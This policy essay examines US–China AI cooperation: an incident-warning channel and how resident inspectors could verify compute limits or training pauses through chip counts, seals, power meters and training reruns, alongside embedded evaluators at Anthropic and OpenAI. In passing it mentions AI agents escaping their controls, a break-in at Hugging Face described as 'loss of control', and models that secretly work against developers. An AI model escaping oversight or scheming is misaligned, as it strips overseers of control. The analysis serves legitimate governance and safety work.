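Triolo says each country would first have to require its main AI companies to report serious incidents, because a government can warn only of incidents it knows about. Someone with technical knowledge would then have to decide whether a reported incident crossed the threshold. He thinks this would probably take dedicated staff, either in existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies.

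### The case for a modest channel

The United States is cautious partly because it wants to stay ahead in AI. Bessent said in May that the two countries could have "wholesome discussions" only because the United States was in the lead. Trump has been reluctant to accept new guardrails for the same reason, and in Shenzhen he again rejected any "globalist regulation" of the technology. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the two countries can agree on. He thinks China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes it harder for either side to accept limits.

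Secrecy is a second reason. Triolo expects that a channel could be useful even when relations are tense, but its survival would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. An honest report of how an AI agent escaped its controls could show a rival how the model works or how to attack it. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would therefore start with a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home.

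Chinese scholars also want limits, for different reasons. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University accepts exchanges on incidents and testing methods if they are reciprocal. But she says China would not accept being "folded passively" into rules the United States had written alone, and she warns against using AI security to justify restrictions on civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange. Wang raises the same worry about the channel, because the governments have not settled who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thinks a sweeping framework is unrealistic and prefers narrow topics on which both countries clearly face the same risk.

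These are reasonable grounds for avoiding a broad treaty or resident experts inside AI companies, whom either government would suspect of spying. They are much weaker grounds for leaving the line unstaffed, because the two governments could name duty officers and hold scheduled calls without revealing anything about a model.

### The case for going further

Kelly and colleagues argue that Washington and Beijing need to be talking regularly before the first AI crisis. The maritime talks partly support this argument. Officers who meet regularly know whom to ask and what the other side means by its terms, but those meetings did not prevent the 2022 suspension.

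Some of the Chinese proposals go further than the September announcements. Xiao suggests technical exchanges on evaluating AI safety, shared terminology, and joint or parallel exercises in which both sides work through an imagined incident. She fears that one country could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. Her colleague Sun Chenghao considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so he would turn the 2024 nuclear statement into detailed procedures for assessing and controlling risk, with red lines that both countries accept. He would also bring in Britain, France and Russia. None of these scholars speaks for the Chinese government.

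On the American side, Sisson wants both leaders to learn quickly of any incident that affects nuclear command systems, and she thinks even a modest agreement could be a foundation for more. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, worries that commanders may come to rely on a machine's recommendations under wartime pressure. He wants concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Both the Chinese exercises and Liao's scenarios would help the two governments work out which warnings they need. Officials could begin with invented cases that reveal no secrets.

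The exercises would also test whether the trade officials who lead the dialogue are the right people to run the channel. Bessent and He are senior enough to reach their presidents, an advantage the Kaesong office lost when its Northern head stopped coming. But they also negotiate tariffs, and Bessent's department helped write the chip restrictions of 16 November. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures that week. Greer has said that chip controls are not on the dialogue's agenda, according to Wang, and China took part in September even though American agencies had just accused six Chinese companies of copying American models. These are encouraging signs, but the two countries' trade truce has a deadline in January 2027, and a government that left the trade talks would also be breaking off contact with the officials in charge of the AI channel.

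## What a liaison office could verify in an AI agreement

The incident channel of September 2026 would carry warnings, and neither government has announced any staff for it. The two governments could go further and let a few of each other's officials live beside a large data centre, as American inspectors once lived beside the missile plant at Votkinsk. The officials could count the computers, notice if any were removed and estimate how heavily they were being used. They could not tell what the computers were being used for, which is what most AI commitments would concern.

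### Chips, racks, cables and power

An AI data centre is a warehouse full of computers. AI chips, processors that can each perform hundreds of trillions of calculations a second, do most of the computing. Technicians mount several chips in a server and stack the servers in a rack, a tall metal cabinet that typically holds a few dozen chips.

Fast cables link the racks so that thousands of chips can train one model together. Training adjusts the weights, the billions of numbers that determine how a model behaves. The chips have to keep exchanging these adjustments, so traffic between racks is heavy. Inference is running a finished model, for example to answer users' questions. A small group of chips can do this with little traffic to the rest.

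A big site also needs heavy power lines, and it needs large cooling units because nearly all the electricity the chips use turns into heat. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, projected that a leading training run in 2030 could need 5 gigawatts, about as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce.

Consider an invented site with 1,000 racks of 64 chips each, or 64,000 chips, which uses 64 megawatts when every chip is busy. Belfield gives 10²⁶ calculations as the size of training run at which governments had begun to apply extra scrutiny. If each chip does 400 trillion useful calculations a second, a run of that size would occupy the whole site for:

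10²⁶ ÷ (64,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 3.9 million seconds, or about 45 days

### A resident team's rounds

The residents would start with an inventory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that inspectors count the chips in a data centre and set up security cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips stay there. This could begin immediately, since it needs access but no new technology. The residents could then check every chip delivered or sent out for repair against the host's list of serial numbers.

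After the count, the team would put numbered seals on the rack doors and on unused network sockets. A broken seal shows that someone has opened a rack but not why, and technicians often have to open racks to replace faulty parts. The host would need to announce these repairs so that the team could watch and fit a new seal.

Power meters provide a rough check on how much the chips are doing. If the host said it had switched off half of them, the site should draw about 32 megawatts, and a reading of 60 would disprove the claim. A reading of 60 would fit a claim that the site was busy, but it would not show what the chips were computing. A host could also run pointless calculations to hide a change from one job to another.

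The team would also sample the host's records of which job used which chips and when. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests that inspectors could ask for meeting notes, code changes and details of computing jobs. Scher thinks companies would accept such requests more readily than resident auditors, but that the requests would provide weaker evidence.

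The team could use the records to account for computing time, much as ABACC accounts for uranium. The invented site has about 561 million chip-hours a year, and the 45-day run would use 69 million of them, or 12 per cent. To rule out a secret run of that size, the team would have to account for at least 88 per cent of the site's time. If the host could spread the run over ten such sites, it would use only 1.2 per cent of each site's time, and the teams would have to account for almost 99 per cent.

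Nobody could open all 1,000 racks every week, so the team would check a random sample. Suppose that the host has altered 1 per cent of the racks, for example by adding undeclared chips or a hidden cable. Each check has a 99 per cent chance of landing on an unaltered rack, so the chance that 300 checks find at least one altered rack is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

Under this formula, the team may pick the same rack twice. If the team avoids repeats, the chance at a site with 1,000 racks rises to about 97 per cent. Both figures are correct only if the inspectors recognise every alteration they see. If they overlook half of the alterations, the 95 per cent figure falls to about 78 per cent. If the host has altered only one rack, there is a 70 per cent chance that the sample will miss it.

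The ten altered racks would hold 640 chips. Alone, they would take more than 12 years to finish the 45-day run, so a liaison office that missed them would not be missing a violation of that size. But they would be more than enough for research. Scher cites an estimate that developers could have produced about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the computing power of fewer than eight Nvidia H100 chips.

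Staffing limits how many sites such a team could cover. A post with two people on duty at all hours needs 2 × 24 × 7 = 336 person-hours a week. At 40 hours each, that takes 8.4 people, so at least nine before allowing for leave. If each person is away for seven weeks a year, it takes ten. At half an hour per rack, one round of 300 checks would take a pair 150 hours, or about a fifth of the post's time in a month.

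Ten sites would therefore need about 100 people from each country, as many as in ABACC's whole pool. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of the technical options, identifies labour as the main limit on physical inspection. Cameras and seals could reduce the labour needed. If they covered the nights, each site would need a pair on duty for only eight hours a day, which is 112 person-hours a week, or three people before allowing for leave.

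### Why the building does not show the computation

The 64,000 chips could be training a forbidden model or answering office workers' questions. The racks would look the same, and the power readings might too. Scher and Thiergart think it would be hard to tell jobs apart by power use if a government was trying to disguise them. It might be feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code, because they could then record the power use of known jobs.

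Other proposed checks examine the computation more directly. In one, the host saves snapshots of a model during training. An inspector picks two snapshots, reruns the training between them with the same code and data, and checks that the result matches the later one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining this with power sensors, so that inspectors could check whether the confirmed jobs account for all the work done. The rerun exposes the host's code, so it has to take place on computers that both governments trust not to leak it. Researchers still need tests that can detect code and data designed to fool inspectors.

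Network taps, devices that copy the data passing between chips, could reveal work that the host had not declared. Each government would have to vet the devices, since a tap that one side built could be used to spy on the other. Security features inside the chips could log what each chip did. These logs would give the clearest view, but a government has little reason to trust a log from a chip that its rival designed.

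Belfield describes a simpler test, in which an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not solve it in time may be running an undeclared job. The auditor learns nothing about the content of any job.

The most practical option for a resident team is probably a limit on the cables connecting groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another but only a slow connection to the rest of the site. The slow connection could carry questions and answers, but not the adjustments that chips have to exchange during a large training run. Residents could inspect the cables without seeing any code.

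| Check | What it could show | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | How many chips are there | Usable now |
| Video tour directed by an auditor | Which chips are there, without a visit | Relatively established |
| Slow links between groups of chips | That the groups cannot efficiently train one model together | Probably needs minor changes to existing technology |
| Power sensors | Whether declared work adds up to the total | Needs suitable sensors and better analysis |
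| Rerunning samples | Whether declared work is genuine | Needs trusted computers and tests for fakes |
| Network taps | Work that does not match the declarations | Needs suitable devices and analysis |
| Logs inside chips | What each chip did | Basic features exist, but may not resist a state |

The entry on video tours comes from *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which suggests using export controls to try out methods that a later AI agreement could adopt. The other ratings follow Scher and Thiergart, and Baker and colleagues. In 2026 Scher still listed checks on what chips are doing among those that need significant development. A resident team could start inspecting the building long before most of these tools were ready, but it could not yet check what the chips were computing.

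### Four possible commitments

A promise to report serious incidents would be hard to check from inside a data centre, because most incidents happen in software. Resident staff could see whether the host's reporting office had people on duty, and how quickly it handled a practice alert. Checking that the host had reported everything would require comparing its reports with the companies' incident logs.

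Resident staff may have a lot to compare. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general called the break-in at Hugging Face one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is one side's allegation in a lawsuit, but it suggests that the logs may contain many incidents besides the best-known one. Neither resident staff nor logs would reveal an incident that nobody had noticed.

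Under a limit on computing power, residents could confirm how many chips a site had, and sensors and job records could narrow down how much work the chips had done. These checks would not reveal a data centre that the host had kept secret. Computing power is also an imperfect measure of danger, because engineers keep finding ways to train better models with the same amount of it. Baker and colleagues warn that confirming compliance with such a limit does not establish that the limit reduces the risk. Testing the finished models would help only somewhat. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure that results mean much outside the test.

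A resident team would be best suited to verifying a pause on AI training, provided the two governments defined the banned training by its size. They could agree to split the chips at each declared site into small groups with slow links between them, and the team would then check the cables and seals. If a site only trained large models, the host could switch it off, and the drop in power use would be hard to fake.

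A pause would be much harder to check if it banned a training method instead of a size. Reinforcement learning, for example, improves a model by rewarding its better attempts at a task. Much of the computing goes into producing those attempts, which is the same work as answering users, so the slow links might not prevent reinforcement learning. Inspectors would have to see the code and job records, and even these would not reveal experiments on a few undeclared chips elsewhere.

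The promise to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions, which the US and China made in the Lima statement of 2024, would be the hardest to verify. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) describes the statement as the most significant result of the two countries' AI talks up to then. Resident staff could discuss launch procedures with the host's officers and perhaps watch an exercise that used invented data. To check the real system, they would have to read its software and records, which neither government is likely to allow. Tsinghua CISS, a Chinese security research centre, expects nuclear secrecy to make mutual transparency difficult in the near term.

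Even reading the software would not show whether a person was exercising judgment, because an officer might have the only key and still do whatever a machine recommended, as the troops in the cargo ship case nearly did. For this commitment, a liaison office could help each side understand the other's rules but could not verify that anyone followed them.

### Who has proposed resident inspectors

Nobody appears to have published a proposal for the United States and China to exchange AI liaison offices. The closest is Scher's plan to place full-time auditors inside selected AI companies to check for banned research. The auditors would work for a verification body, which could draw its staff from several of the countries in the agreement. Scher cites the precedent of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

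The proposal is only a short entry in a catalogue of 28 possible measures, and it does not give the number of auditors, the length of their postings or their legal protection. Scher ranks the auditors second among 12 measures for companies that declare themselves, behind software that reviews code automatically. The nuclear precedent is easier than the case he has in mind because those inspectors work for their own government in their own country, so Votkinsk and ABACC are closer matches.

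Other plans rely on visits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that Scher uses as his starting point, would allow challenge inspections modelled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. It would also share declarations, monitoring data and inspection results with the United States and China so that each could reach its own conclusions. A country cannot refuse a challenge inspection under that convention, but Scher notes that no country has ever requested one. Governments' reluctance to invoke this right weakens it, whereas resident staff can check things every day without accusing anyone. Belfield proposes an international agency that would begin by testing AI models and only later try out data centre inspections.

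MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, oppose any arms-control-style deal. They want the two governments to exchange technical advice on shared risks, but to exclude access to American models. That would rule out inspectors but not a liaison office used only for talks. They also want each delegation to include technical experts alongside senior officials. Posting a few such experts to each embassy would be a cheap way to start.

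### Outside evaluators in American AI companies

American AI companies have begun a domestic version of the experiment. In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, pledged to host independent evaluators inside the company. On 12 September, Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a voluntary White House accord that included a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

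Anthropic has so far gone further than OpenAI. It announced on 15 October that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to Reuters (*Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*). They may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

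Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted material. Similarly, the host of an INF inspection could add comments to the inspection report. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the company compared the arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks. Unlike a bank, however, Anthropic was able to choose who would examine it.

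OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November. METR will study alignment (whether models behave as their developers intend) and monitoring during the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will look for models that could secretly work against their developers. Goodfire will analyse models during training, and Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks. Belfield notes that training a leading model takes months, so six weeks would cover only part of a run.

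These terms fall short of what Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, says that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo's researchers must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved. OpenAI can also withhold information from them for security or intellectual property reasons, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

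OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) fairly judges that the pilot and the choice of assessors are welcome, but that the pilot does not meet Altman's pledge.

Employees may also be afraid to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. An American engineer who told a Chinese official about a safety problem would risk far more than losing a job, so a foreign resident team should not count on staff to volunteer information.

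Whether evaluators should have financial ties to the companies they evaluate is also unsettled. Anthropic will pay Accenture, a consulting firm that already runs a joint business group with it, to carry out evaluations. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter in which evaluators argued against such ties. A foreign government's inspectors would be more independent in this respect, since the host company would not be their client.

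The evaluators are mostly from the same country as the people they assess, and the companies invited them, yet they still had difficulty negotiating access. Chinese inspectors in an American company, or American inspectors in a Chinese one, could expect much less access. But they could count chips and check cables without seeing internal messages or unreleased models.

### Objections to resident inspectors

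An inspector who can open a rack could also plant a listening device or copy the weights of a leading model, which would fit on a few portable drives. Fear of espionage helped rule out mixed crews at the nuclear risk reduction centres in 1987, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists access and security among the concerns that could disrupt the AI talks. To keep the residents away from any data, the two governments could have the host's technicians open the racks while the residents watched, just as Russian technicians operated the detectors at Novouralsk. A third country could also supply the inspectors, as in Sinai.

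Scher doubts that company security could stop a determined state even without inspectors inside, so the risk they add may also be smaller than it seems. This would do little to reassure a company, since an inspector in the building still gives a thief one more way in. The argument works for counting chips and checking cables, but not for checks that require access to code.

Trade secrets are harder to protect, because the same information can be valuable to a competitor and necessary for judging risk. Reuters reports that this has already led to redactions and to disputes between AI companies and their evaluators. Software could review the code and report to inspectors only whether it breaks a rule. Scher points out that inspectors would have to be sure that the review took place every time and that nobody had tricked the software. Until they can be sure of both, an agreement is safer if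 it depends on what inspectors can check without the code.

The data centres mostly belong to companies, which are not parties to an agreement between governments. Earlier arms control agreements also faced this legal obstacle. Soviet inspectors monitored a plant in Utah that the company Hercules ran, and the Chemical Weapons Convention obliges governments to give inspectors access to facility records. But Hercules had good reason to cooperate because it made missile parts for the Pentagon. AI companies sell mostly to private customers, so governments would need another form of pressure. Belfield suggests that governments could let companies buy large numbers of advanced chips only if the companies accept oversight.

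Secret data centres are the most serious objection, and Scher also considers them the most difficult problem. Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings, because few companies can make the most advanced chips. Belfield counts only one to three companies at many steps of the supply chain. If inspectors knew how many chips a country had received, and residents knew how many were in the declared sites, the difference would be the number still to find. This works only for chips counted when they were made, and smugglers would try to avoid the count.

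Detecting the rest would depend on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. A secret project now needs human experts, who might talk, but Scher expects AI systems to take over much of the research. A hidden site would then need computing power but very few people. Residents at the declared sites could still make cheating harder if the training code there were reviewed, because a government that had secretly developed a forbidden method would risk discovery by using it on its largest computers.

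The monitors at Novouralsk served for two months and found the same pipes when they returned, but an AI company may rewrite its training code several times in that period. Resident monitors could concentrate on chips, cables and power, which change slowly, and leave the code to visiting specialists and automatic tools. Bringing the same people back for repeated tours, as at Votkinsk, would help them keep up with other changes.

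The tools are not yet good enough to rely on. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in, their team spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that it gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, wrote that the agents' work was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones. As training methods improve, a fixed limit on computing power will also permit more capable models each year, so the two governments would have to keep renegotiating the limit even if the residents reported every chip correctly.
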